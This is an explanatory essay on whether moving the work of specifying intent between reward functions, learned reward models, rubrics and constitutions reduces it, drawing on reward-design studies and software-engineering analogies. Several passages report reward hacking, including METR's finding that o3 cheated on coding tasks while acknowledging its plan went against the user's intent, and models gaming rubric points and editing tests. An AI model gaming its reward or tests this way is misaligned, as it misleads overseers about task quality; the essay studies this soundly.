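# Does Relocating the Specification Burden Ever Reduce It?

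## Intent, specifications and three measures of burden

In artificial intelligence, specification is the work of telling a system what people want from it. The *intent* is what the people responsible for a system want it to do, including what they have not put into words. Nobody can give a system an intent directly, so developers build an *artifact* to convey it, such as a formula that scores behaviour, a network that predicts human approval, a checklist or a document of principles. Developers have adopted one kind of artifact after another, partly because earlier kinds were hard to get right.

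Each such change is a *relocation*, meaning that it moves part of the specification from one artifact, person or time to another. The *specification burden* is the total work, expertise and residual risk of error involved in getting intent into a system, across all stages. It is an open question whether relocations lower that burden or only change who bears it and when.

Specifying intent is hard even in the simplest case. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the task as capturing what a user or a society intends without leaving out important constraints or causing unwanted side effects. It warns that even with one person whose preferences are fixed and well defined, a subtle mistake can produce unacceptable results if the system optimises rigidly for the literal specification.

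### Policies, rewards and proxies

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and changes its behaviour to get more. The system's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose what to do. A *reward function* gives a number to each state or action. A *trajectory* is one run of behaviour from start to finish, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards, $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, lets later rewards count for less. Training searches for a policy with a high average return. This search is called *optimisation*, though it need not reach the best policy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the word for any search that tends to move towards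 higher reward.

A reward function is nearly always a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the intent. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing tests for working code. When a system scores well on the proxy but fails the intent, this is called *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that better training algorithms can make the problem worse, because a strong optimiser may find an intricate loophole that a weak one would have missed.

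OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mild case of a proxy departing from its intent. The company had trained ChatGPT with a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles users could select, but the reward also favored a particular kind of metaphor. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI later audited, it scored answers mentioning goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", and the habit spread to answers given without it. Much of the work came long after OpenAI wrote the reward, when staff had to notice the pattern, trace it, withdraw the reward and filter the training data.

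### One intent in five artifacts

Suppose a household robot has to clear a dining table the way its owner wants. She tells it to put the dishes in the sink and the rubbish in the bin. She also wants her half-finished crossword left where it is and her good plates laid flat instead of stacked, but she doesn't think to mention either. People normally leave some preferences unstated. A benchmark of household chores in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (2025) includes a preference for laying things flat because people differ on such points. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that carries a box across a room. Its owner wants it not to break the vase on the way, but listing every constraint of that kind is laborious and brittle.

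An engineer could write reward terms, such as a point for each dish in the sink and a penalty for each breakage. In a simulated table-cleaning task from *VLMgineer* (2025), for instance, coloured cubes represent dust, and the reward is their average progress towards a target circle.

She could add a *shaping potential*, a function that rates how promising each state of the table is, perhaps by how few dishes remain on it. The reward at each step then includes the change in that rating, so the robot gets some guidance before it finishes the job.

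The owner could instead watch video clips two at a time and pick the better clip in each pair. A network trained to predict her choices, called a *reward model*, then supplies the reward.

A *rubric* is a checklist of weighted criteria, and a person or model called the *verifier* decides which of them the robot has met. Roboticists already evaluate robots this way. In *$\pi_0$* (2024), a robot clearing a table gets one point per correctly sorted object, out of 7 on an easy table and 12 on a hard one. The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) divides table wiping into approaching (2 points), picking up the cloth (2), wiping away all the stains (5) and returning (1).

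Finally, developers could write a *constitution*, a document of principles in ordinary language, and use it to train a model. The principles might be to leave the table as its owner would expect to find it, not to throw away anything she might still want, and to ask when unsure.

In every case, either a person or the model has to recognize that the owner might still want a half-finished crossword. With reward terms or a checklist, the author must think of the crossword in advance. With clips, one must show a crossword going into the bin, and the owner must notice it. The written principles never mention crosswords, so they depend on the model being able to work this out.

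### Error rate, effort and exploitability

The *error rate* is how often an artifact, or the judge applying it, disagrees with the intent. One can measure it by asking the person who holds the intent to judge a sample of behaviour and counting the disagreements. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) turns such judgments into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. The person ranks the two behaviours in each pair, and the reward function ranks the same pairs by their returns. If there are no ties, the score is $(P-Q)/(P+Q)$, where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and $Q$ the number on which they differ. If they agree on eight pairs out of ten, for example, the score is 0.6. Scores range from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

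Their driving example shows how a reward that looks reasonable can go wrong. A safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A driver who crashes one time in ten then averages $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so the reward ranks that driver above a parked car, although few passengers would.

*Expertise and effort* covers who must do the work and how much of it there is. Researchers can count hours, attempts and judgements, record people's qualifications, and ask them how hard the work felt. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, did most of this with eleven practitioners who tuned the eight weights of a reward for a simulated spacecraft landing. All eleven had a master's degree or a doctorate. Six saw the alignment score as they worked and five did not. The researchers measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index,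 a standard questionnaire, and then trained agents on each person's final reward to see whether it worked.

With the score, practitioners reported a 30% lower workload, and their agents landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% without it. The groups were tiny and the standard errors were close to 20 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Practitioners with the score still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. Only the practitioners filled in the workload questionnaire, so it did not cover the work of a domain expert, who had first compared 148 pairs of video clips to establish what counted as a good landing.

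*Exploitability* is how much worse the outcome gets, judged by the intent, when a system is optimised against the artifact. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a precise version of this idea. It starts from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving under which the proxy and the true reward rise and fall together. Reward hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy achieved. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do, but the correlation breaks down once a policy is trained to maximise speed.

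A reward model with a low error rate can still be exploitable. It might misjudge only one clip in a thousand, but if that clip shows dishes swept onto the floor out of the camera's view, a well-optimised policy may routinely sweep them there. Some numerical errors, however, don't matter. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant is wrong everywhere but still ranks every behaviour correctly.

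Observing exploitability requires a second measure that plays no part in training. Leike and colleagues built small simulated worlds, each with a visible reward and a hidden "performance function" that captures what the designers really want. Outside such worlds, researchers have to improvise a measure. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, combines hidden tests, language-model judges, and a check for edited test files, and compares all three with human review. For Wahi, the sign of exploitation is a proxy score that rises while independently assessed quality falls. He warns against comparing the size of such gaps across unrelated tasks, because the scales differ.

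Measured exploitability can vary widely even for one model on one developer's tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one suite of tasks and in every run on a particular task from another. METR suggests that the visible scoring code on the second suite may explain part of the difference. Its staff reviewed suspicious runs by hand, which sometimes required familiarity with the task and a careful reading of the code. The work of measuring exploitability should therefore count as part of the burden.

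### What counts as a reduction

Relocating the burden reduces it if the result is equally good behaviour for less total work and risk, or better behaviour for the same total. That total has to include judging and checking as well as writing. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises a reward subject to limits, "simply shifts the difficulty" to choosing the constraints and weights. Checking is the easiest stage to leave out. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models argues that for coding agents it has become easy to generate an elaborate solution and harder to verify one reliably.

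In an invented example, two table-clearing robots end up behaving equally well, one with a hand-written reward and the other with a learned reward. A serious failure after release would take 100 hours of work to repair. The chance of such a failure is 10% with the hand-written reward and 20% with the learned one, so the expected repair work is 10 hours and 20 hours respectively.

| Stage | Hand-written reward | Reward model from clips |
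|---|---:|---:|
| Writing and tuning (engineer) | 40 | 4 |
| Judging clips (owner) | 0 | 30 |
| Checking the trained robot (engineer) | 10 | 16 |
| Expected repair (engineer) | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | **60** | **70** |

Writing now takes a tenth as long, which looks like a large improvement if you read only the first row, but the total has gone up by ten hours.

The result depends on what one counts, though. The table counts an hour of the owner's time the same as an hour of the engineer's. The learned reward cuts the engineer's work from 60 hours to 40 but adds 30 hours for the owner, so it is the smaller burden only if an engineer's hour is worth more than 1.5 of the owner's. Reuse can also change the result. If a second household needs another 30 hours of work on the hand-written reward but only 10 on the learned one, the totals become 90 hours and 80. The definition doesn't settle whether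 the true total can change, though some people hold that it never does.

### Four outcomes of a relocation

When a piece of information is removed from one artifact, either nobody needs it any more, another person supplies it, a machine supplies it, or it is supplied later. One relocation can produce several of these outcomes.

Leaving out information that nobody needs reduces the burden, and such information does exist. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one, so leaving out the kitchen is safe in that sense, though it gives the robot no reason to clean the kitchen. If the bedroom is left out as well, the proxy wrongly ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. In this example, an omission is safe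 only while the omitted items together matter no more than any single item that remains. The numbers in a shaping potential can be dispensable in a stronger sense. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, with the right form, they do not change the ranking of behaviours that all start from the same conditions.

Often the information is still necessary, but another person provides it. A domain expert knows the task, a practitioner knows reinforcement learning, and they pass the specification between them. This can save effort, since the owner already knows about her crossword and the engineer would have to find out. Shi and Knox (2026) describe reward design as still largely restricted to experts, and in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* they try to open it to others. In their procedure, a person starts from a plain-language description, works out measurable outcomes, and then answers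 preference questions that set the weights. But the procedure also requires knowledge of which outcomes cause which, and they suggest that human experts may have to provide it.

A machine can fill the gap if it has the right information and acts on it, but neither is guaranteed. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) reports that a language model prompted with an extremely detailed description of a task often wrote a reward function no better aligned than one it wrote with no description. METR found that o3 could understand a user's intent and still cheat. After o3 had produced a plan to cheat on a programming task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times.

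Postponement is harder to judge, because some information may not be available at the start with any reasonable effort. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses "specification uncertainty" for the position of people who could state their preferences given enough time but, with almost none, do not know which specification represents them. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) allows that interaction may partly create what people want, as well as reveal it. The Qwen Team observe that people often cannot say everything they expect until a counterexample exposes the omission. The owner who sees the robot reach for her crossword can correct it in a second, without having foreseen the problem. If she is out of the room, she loses the crossword. Late correction took more work in the case of OpenAI's goblins. By the time the company found their cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training,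 and its coding tool needed a separate instruction to keep them out.

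## The argument that difficulty moves and never shrinks

Software designers have long held that some difficulty can be moved but not removed. Around 1984 the computer scientist Larry Tesler proposed a law of conservation of complexity: "Every application has an inherent amount of irreducible complexity." He thought the only choice was whether the user, the application's developer or the developer of the underlying platform deals with it. His web page, *The Law of Conservation of Complexity*, collects later versions, some of them stronger than his. In a 2008 book on software architecture, Dino Esposito and Andrea Saltarello write that the total in a software system "is always constant" and can only move between layers. Their version rules out any reduction, but Tesler's sets only a minimum, so a system that starts well above it can still be made much simpler.

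Applied to specification, the stronger version holds that relocation never lowers the burden. The argument for it has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Intent contains information that the system lacks.
2. That information has to come from people.
3. Every artifact needs an interpreter or a learner, whose mistakes are specification mistakes too.
4. Optimisation finds mistakes wherever they lie.
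5. So moving the specification leaves the total unchanged.

### The pointers problem

Much of what people want concerns things they never observe directly. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth, who writes on the theory of AI alignment, treats a person as an ideal reasoner with a mental model of the world. The senses supply raw data, such as light reaching the eye, and the person infers the rest, including trees, cars, and whether a friend is happy. Statisticians call such inferred quantities *latent variables*. Wentworth argues that human values depend mostly on latent variables, and on their actual states rather than on anyone's estimates of them. For example, people want others to be happy, not just to look happy.

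The same goes for the dining table. The owner wants clean plates, but she sees only how they look. If she trains the robot by choosing between video clips, she can only reward it for making the plates look clean.

Wentworth's main example is an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. The person would hate that world, but the pictures probably don't show the killing, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If a few pictures do show mass graves, through news reports, the person ranks those worlds low, but the AI may learn only that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

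One repair is to have the person rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures of the results. This relocates the specification, and the difficulty moves with it. To rank actions well, the person must predict their consequences, which requires an accurate model of the world and more processing power than anyone has. The person may also lack the concepts to understand some actions, just as a premodern thinker might have had no way to make sense of genetic engineering.

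Introspection doesn't solve the problem either, because it is partial and unreliable. Some of the variables that matter have never crossed the person's mind, such as the happiness of a stranger she will never meet. Others correspond to nothing real, and it is unclear what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. The pointers problem gets its name because concepts feel from the inside like pointers to real things, but somebody still has to work out what they point to.

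Wentworth's argument supports the premise that intent contains information the system lacks. Wentworth also argues that people may be unable to supply that information when asked. But the system may lack less information about some concepts than about others. Wentworth thinks "tree" refers to a pattern that even an alien with a very different picture of the world could recognise, because examining one tree helps to predict others. A system could find such a pattern for itself, and people would only have to indicate that they mean it.

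### Behaviour that fits opposite goals

A system might watch what people do instead of asking them questions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* does this by looking for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine which reward function a person has, even for an observer who can predict everything the person does.

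Because people make systematic mistakes, the observer has to infer both the reward function $R$ and the *planner* $p$, the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it is given.

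Suppose the owner always leaves a half-finished crossword on the table. Let $R$ be 1 if she leaves it and 0 if she throws it away. At least three pairs of planner and reward fit her behavior.

| Her planner | Reward for leaving it | Reward for binning it | What she does | What a capable robot would do with that reward |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Leaves it | Leave it |
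| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Leaves it | Bin it |
| Indifferent: leaves it whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Leaves it | Either |

The anti-rational pair fits because two sign changes cancel. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. Watching her in more situations won't necessarily help, because we can build the same three pairs for whatever she does there.

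A wrong guess can be very costly. *Regret* is the return of the best possible policy minus the return of the policy a system actually follows. Using an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that if nothing is known about the planner, then for any policy $\pi$ the system might follow,

$$\max_{R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

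In words, some reward function that the behaviour cannot rule out gives the system at least half of the worst regret possible.

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program, so $(-p,-R)$ is always about as simple as $(p,R)$. All three pairs in the table are also close to the simplest that fit, because any fitting pair determines the policy, and a few short steps turn the policy into each of the three.

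The last part of their case is less secure, though the result about minus signs does not depend on it. They conjecture that a realistic account of someone's wishes and biases is far more complicated than these three pairs. It would have to record, for instance, how much an irrelevant number sways what she will pay for chocolate, and why it sways her less over wine. But human behaviour is itself very complicated, and a complicated account of it might still be the shortest one.

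Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that observation cannot supply. Humans must share some already, since they often agree about one another's motives. The need for these assumptions strongly supports the premise that information has to come from people, but it leaves open how much. In the crossword example, the single assumption that the owner tends to act in line with her wishes eliminates the anti-rational pair, but other wrong pairs would remain. Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that minimal assumptions and enough data will be sufficient to infer the rest. If so, a few statements from people could replace a great deal of instruction, and the burden would not be constant.

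### Interpreters and optimisers

An artifact has an effect only when a person or machine interprets it, and that effect depends partly on the interpreter. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, a method called EARS has a language model state preferences based on a task description, then learns a reward function from those preferences. The resulting reward functions were better aligned than those that language models wrote directly from the same description.

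Learners vary in a similar way. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) examines the stage when developers adjust a language model's behaviour after its initial training on text. If the reward leaves something unspecified, the behaviour it reinforces depends on the training examples and the model's existing tendencies. A quirk that comes from a handful of examples is hard to foresee, so a rubric's author is unlikely to have written a criterion against it.

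The EARS result supports the premise about interpreters, but it is hard to reconcile with the conclusion because the error shrank while the description stayed the same. Anyone who argues that difficulty is constant has to find the missing work elsewhere, perhaps in the design of EARS or in the extra computation.

The premise about optimisation rests on how rubrics are scored. Many add up points, so the expected score is a weighted average, $\sum_i w_i p_i / \sum_i w_i$, where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability that a response meets it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a medical example in which a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care earns as many points as a reminder to stay hydrated. The decision takes clinical reasoning that the model may not have, while the reminder is very easy to add. Suppose that a given amount of training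 could raise the chance of a correct decision by 2 percentage points, or the chance of a reminder by 40. Training on the reminder would then raise the expected score by twenty times as much.

The paper also tests this incentive without training a model, by altering answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the score substantially. Rephrasing an answer without changing its meaning changed the score by only about one point, so noise in the grading doesn't explain the larger gains.

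*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern after training. In the rubrics it examines, 90.2% of the weight is for including something in a response and only 8.6% is for leaving something out. With training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of omission criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses also grew longer and made more incorrect claims. These correlations don't establish that the lopsided weights caused the decline.

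In both papers, the optimiser exploits easy ways to earn points. The premise that optimisation finds mistakes *wherever* they lie is a stronger claim. A mistake that is harder to exploit than the task is to do properly may do little harm, so an author who removes only the easily exploited mistakes could make an artifact much less exploitable without making it perfect.

### The specification trap

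Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow. It also requires that every artifact need the same amount of information, that supplying it take the same effort, and that the remaining mistakes be equally harmful. *The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives one reason to expect something similar. It infers from the failure of many very different proposals for aligning AI that a single "hard core" blocks them all. But people might get past a shared obstacle more easily by one route than by another.

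A more philosophical case comes from Spizzirri (2025), in *Exploring Syntropic Frameworks in AI Alignment*. The paper introduces a "specification trap", which became the title of a revised version in 2026. It rests on three grounds:

- The *is-ought gap*, which the philosopher David Hume identified: no description of what people do entails what anyone ought to do. A record of which answers people preferred is only a description.
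- *Value pluralism*, which Spizzirri takes from Isaiah Berlin: some values, such as liberty and equality, conflict and have no common scale on which to weigh them.
- The *extended frame problem*: any fixed account of values will misfit later circumstances, partly because AI itself changes those circumstances.

Spizzirri concludes from the is-ought gap, pluralism and the frame problem that a complete specification of values is probably impossible in principle. That would keep the difficulty above zero, but none of the three grounds makes it constant. The is-ought gap means that developers must add at least one value judgement to their data, but it doesn't determine how many. Pluralism means that an artifact which settles a real conflict will be wrong by somebody's standards, but a robot that follows each household's own wishes about plates overrules fewer people than one that imposes the majority's.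 The frame problem means that specifications go out of date, though instructions for clearing a table probably do so more slowly than a code of medical ethics. Spizzirri accepts that retraining a system every hour leaves its specification less stale than retraining it every month.

Spizzirri comes closest to arguing that the difficulty never shrinks when responding to proposals for avoiding it. Developers might specify rules for resolving conflicts between values, instead of the values themselves, but those rules are also values that people disagree about. Or developers might specify a procedure of rational reflection and let it produce the values, but philosophers disagree about the right procedure. The same kind of problem returns at each level, though not necessarily at the same size. For example, *iterated amplification* is a proposal to break the task of judging an AI into smaller parts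 that a person or a trusted model can check. In Spizzirri's view, this makes each fixed specification smaller but doesn't eliminate the need for them.

Spizzirri's own remedy also relocates the burden. It moves the hard choices from writing down values to designing a process through which AI agents would acquire them by interacting with others. In the 2025 version, Spizzirri argues that this "reduces fragility" while leaving some normative assumptions in place. This claim of reduction was untested, because the planned experiment, with "infant" agents in the video game Minecraft, had yet to produce results. In the revised version, Spizzirri attributes the trap to "closure", in which a system optimises a fixed target and interprets it through fixed concepts, but leaves open whether some closed method could still escape it. For AI used as a tool, Spizzirri calls there only for correct specification,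 monitoring and containment.

Spizzirri is in one respect more pessimistic than the conservation argument. Spizzirri argues in the revised version that a fixed specification becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. If so, the total difficulty could grow.

### Essential and accidental difficulty

Software engineers had a similar dispute about whether new tools could ever make programming easy. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divides the difficulties of software into *essential* ones, which are inherent in the software itself, and *accidental* ones, which come from how it is currently produced. Programmers who worked in machine code had to keep track of bits and registers that were unrelated to the program's purpose. High-level languages freed them from this work, and no one else had to start doing it by hand. By Brooks's account, most observers credited those languages with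 at least a fivefold gain in productivity, along with better reliability.

Specification may contain accidental difficulty of the same sort. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compares the effort of answering preference questions about a robot's behaviour with that of guiding a robot's arm through the task by hand. Physical demand on the NASA workload questionnaire averaged 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for the guiding. Moving the arm isn't part of knowing what one wants, so this looks like a real saving. The study found no evidence that the questions took more mental effort, but it could have missed an increase because it had only a dozen participants and the figures for guiding came from a different study.

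People can also create difficulty by dividing a problem badly. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarises an essay by the researcher Alex Turner. He criticises the common strategy of capturing what people want very accurately in a formula, training an AI on the formula, and then getting the AI to care about nothing else. Turner argues that each step adds either a serious, unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. If he is right, developers who drop the strategy reduce the total difficulty.

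Brooks was more interested in how little such savings could achieve. If a share $a$ of the work is accidental, removing that share makes the job $1/(1-a)$ times as fast. The hand-written reward for the dining table took 60 hours. If 24 of those hours went on getting code to run, removing them would cut the job to 36 hours, making it about 1.7 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, 54 of the 60 hours would have to be accidental.

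Brooks doubted that the accidental share of software work was still close to that high. He thought the hardest part was deciding what to build, because clients "do not know what they want". Even a perfect proof of correctness shows only that a program meets its specification. These points seem to support the conservation argument, but Brooks thought people could tackle the essential part too. He recommended quick prototypes, because clients cannot specify a modern system correctly until they have tried some version of it.

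Someone who believes difficulty is constant could reply that only the essential part stays constant. No evidence could refute this reply if its defenders can label any difficulty "accidental" once it has disappeared, so they have to name the essential difficulties in advance. They could plausibly count finding out that the owner wants her crossword left alone as essential, but not getting the reward code to run.

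### Amortisation

An artifact that takes a lot of effort to make can also save effort overall if it is reused, because the initial effort is spread over many tasks. This is called *amortisation*. Brooks points out that using $n$ copies of a program in effect multiplies its developers' productivity by $n$.

In another invented case, a hand-written reward takes 60 hours for each household. A shared reward model takes 5,000 hours to build, plus 10 hours to adapt to each household. For $n$ households the totals are $60n$ and $5{,}000 + 10n$ hours, which are equal when $n = 100$.

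| Households | Separate rewards, total hours | Shared model, total hours | Shared model, hours per household |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 600 | 5,100 | 510 |
| 100 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 60,000 | 15,000 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 600,000 | 105,000 | 10.5 |

With a thousand households, the shared model saves 45,000 hours of work without shifting them to anyone else. But the work per household never falls below 10 hours, because somebody has to add each owner's particular wishes.

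The mathematics of description length allows the same kind of saving, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann note that switching languages changes the length by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them, but that this constant can be arbitrarily large. Once somebody has built the translator, everyone who has it can use the shorter descriptions.

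Tesler himself used his law to argue for saving time. According to Laws of UX's *Tesler's law*, he wanted Apple's management and independent software companies to adopt shared standards. He objected to an engineer saving a week of work if a million users then lost a minute a day. The users would lose about 16,700 hours every day, while the engineer would save perhaps 40 hours once. Tesler therefore did not think the total number of hours people spend was irreducible.

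People who share an artifact also share its faults. If a fault in the shared reward model adds 50 hours of work for each of the thousand households, the total rises from 15,000 to 65,000 hours, more than separate rewards would have taken. One central repair might take much less time, provided someone notices the fault early.

A shared artifact may also fit badly, as Brooks's history of payroll software illustrates. In 1960 the buyer of a $2 million computer could afford another $250,000 for a customised payroll program. Later buyers of $50,000 machines could not, so they changed their payroll procedures to suit the packages on sale, which had become only slightly more flexible. Part of the saving therefore came from customers giving up what they had wanted. An owner who gets used to finding her good plates stacked has also given up what she wanted, and counting hours does not measure that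 loss.

### What each premise predicts

Each step of the argument predicts something that researchers can check.

1. If intent contains information that systems lack, they should fail wherever people have unusual wishes and nobody has stated them. A model that left the crossword alone without instructions, because it had already learned enough about people, would count against this.
2. If the information has to come from people, the error rate should rise when they contribute less. For the total to stay constant, each piece of information must also cost them the same in every form. That fails if people find it easier to judge behaviour than to produce or describe it.
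3. If interpreters add specification mistakes, changing the interpreter should change the behaviour even when the artifact stays the same. Constancy also requires a better interpreter to cost as much work as it saves, over all its uses.
4. If optimisation finds mistakes wherever they lie, then under every kind of artifact the proxy score should pull away from independently measured quality as optimisation gets stronger. An artifact for which the gap stayed small would be a counterexample.
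5. If the total never changes, two artifacts that lead to equally good behaviour should cost the same once researchers add up the writing, judging, checking and repair. One well-measured reduction would refute this. A long series of failed relocations could show only that reductions are rare.

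## Reward functions written by hand

A designer who writes a reward function by hand usually starts by choosing *features*, measurable quantities such as the number of dishes in the sink or the speed of a car. The designer then gives each feature a weight. The reward for a step is the weighted sum $r = \sum_i w_i \phi_i$, where $\phi_i$ is the value of feature $i$ at that step and $w_i$ is its weight. The reward depends only on the chosen features, and the weights determine how much of one the system will give up for another.

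Knox's lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* reproduce several published rewards for self-driving cars. One from 2019 has four terms. A car travelling at $v$ km/h, within an allowed range of 40 to 80, earns $(v-40)/40$ at each step. It loses 10 for a collision, gains 0.5 for overtaking and loses 0.25 for changing lane. Each term looks reasonable by itself, but a car at 80 km/h earns 1 point per step, so ten steps at that speed offset the penalty for a collision.

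Designers mostly find their weights by trial and error. They write a candidate reward, pick a learning algorithm, train a policy and watch what it does. If they don't like the result, they change the reward and start again. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. Some researchers now automate parts of the loop. The EARS method from *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, for example, also uses language models to propose the features.

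Designing a reward function by trial and error shifts a little of the specification burden from writing the function to watching the policies it produces. The designer no longer has to foresee what each weight will do, but has to train a policy for every attempt and recognise what is wrong with it.

### Rewards add up

People tend to choose rewards by asking which states are better than others. But a learner adds up the rewards over a whole run, and the two methods can give opposite answers.

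Suppose a robot has to reach a door five steps away. With a reward of −1 for every step, walking straight there scores −5 and a nine-step detour scores −9, so the robot takes the short way. Adding 2 to every reward doesn't change how the states compare with one another, but the straight walk now scores 5 and the detour 9, so the robot does best by never arriving. Adding a constant to the total for a run is harmless, but Knox points out that adding one at every step is harmless only if all runs last equally long.

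The same thing can happen when a robot clears a dining table. If it earns a point each time it puts a dish in the sink, it can take the dish out and put it back to earn another.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) found that people readily create such loops. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, they asked 39 people recruited online to train virtual dogs to reach a house by a path without stepping into the garden. Participants watched single moves and responded to each on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). One sequence of six moves led up the path and back through the garden to where it began. Its rewards added up to +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 participants gave it a positive total. A dog that maximized its total reward would have kept repeating this loop and never entered the house.

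Ho and his colleagues think that people use reward as a comment on an action, meaning "that was right", and expect the learner to take it that way. Most participants (92%) thought a dog would accept two scoldings for the sake of four praises, so they did not assume that dogs ignore later rewards. The habit also partly persisted with practice. When 37 other people trained a single dog over eight simulated days, 24 still rewarded the loop on the last day. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues also had people train learning algorithms interactively, and again found a strong bias towards using reward as communication.

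### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues tested 30 people who had done research with reinforcement learning or studied it in depth, 17 of them PhD students. The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps, and at each step it can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The goal is to be hungry for as few steps as possible.

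A reward function for this world is four numbers, one for each state: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. In that order, $[0, 0, 1, 1]$ expresses the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Participants had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and they thought aloud as they worked.

Of the 30 functions participants submitted, 53% failed to encode the task. The researchers calculated the best policy for each function and checked whether it kept the agent fed as well as the best policy for $[0, 0, 1, 1]$ did. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the functions passed, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners. Each newly trained agent got a random layout, so a participant who happened to see easy layouts could miss the fault.

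Most participants (83%) reasoned about which states were better, but only 30% mentioned how rewards add up. One participant, P25, assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 to being both. P25 also considered thirst worse than hunger, and so chose the reward function $[-1.0, 0.3, -0.35, 1.0]$. The best policy for that function is to stay at the water and drink forever.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why. In the smaller of the study's two grids, with food and water in opposite corners, the walk between them is nine steps. An agent that reaches the food without getting thirsty will eat about nine times, on average, before it gets thirsty and has to walk back to the water.

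| What the agent does | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Walks to the food, hungry only | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eats, neither hungry nor thirsty | 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Walks back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| **Whole trip** | **27** | | **2.7** |
| **Stays at the water instead** | **27** | **0.3** | **8.1** |

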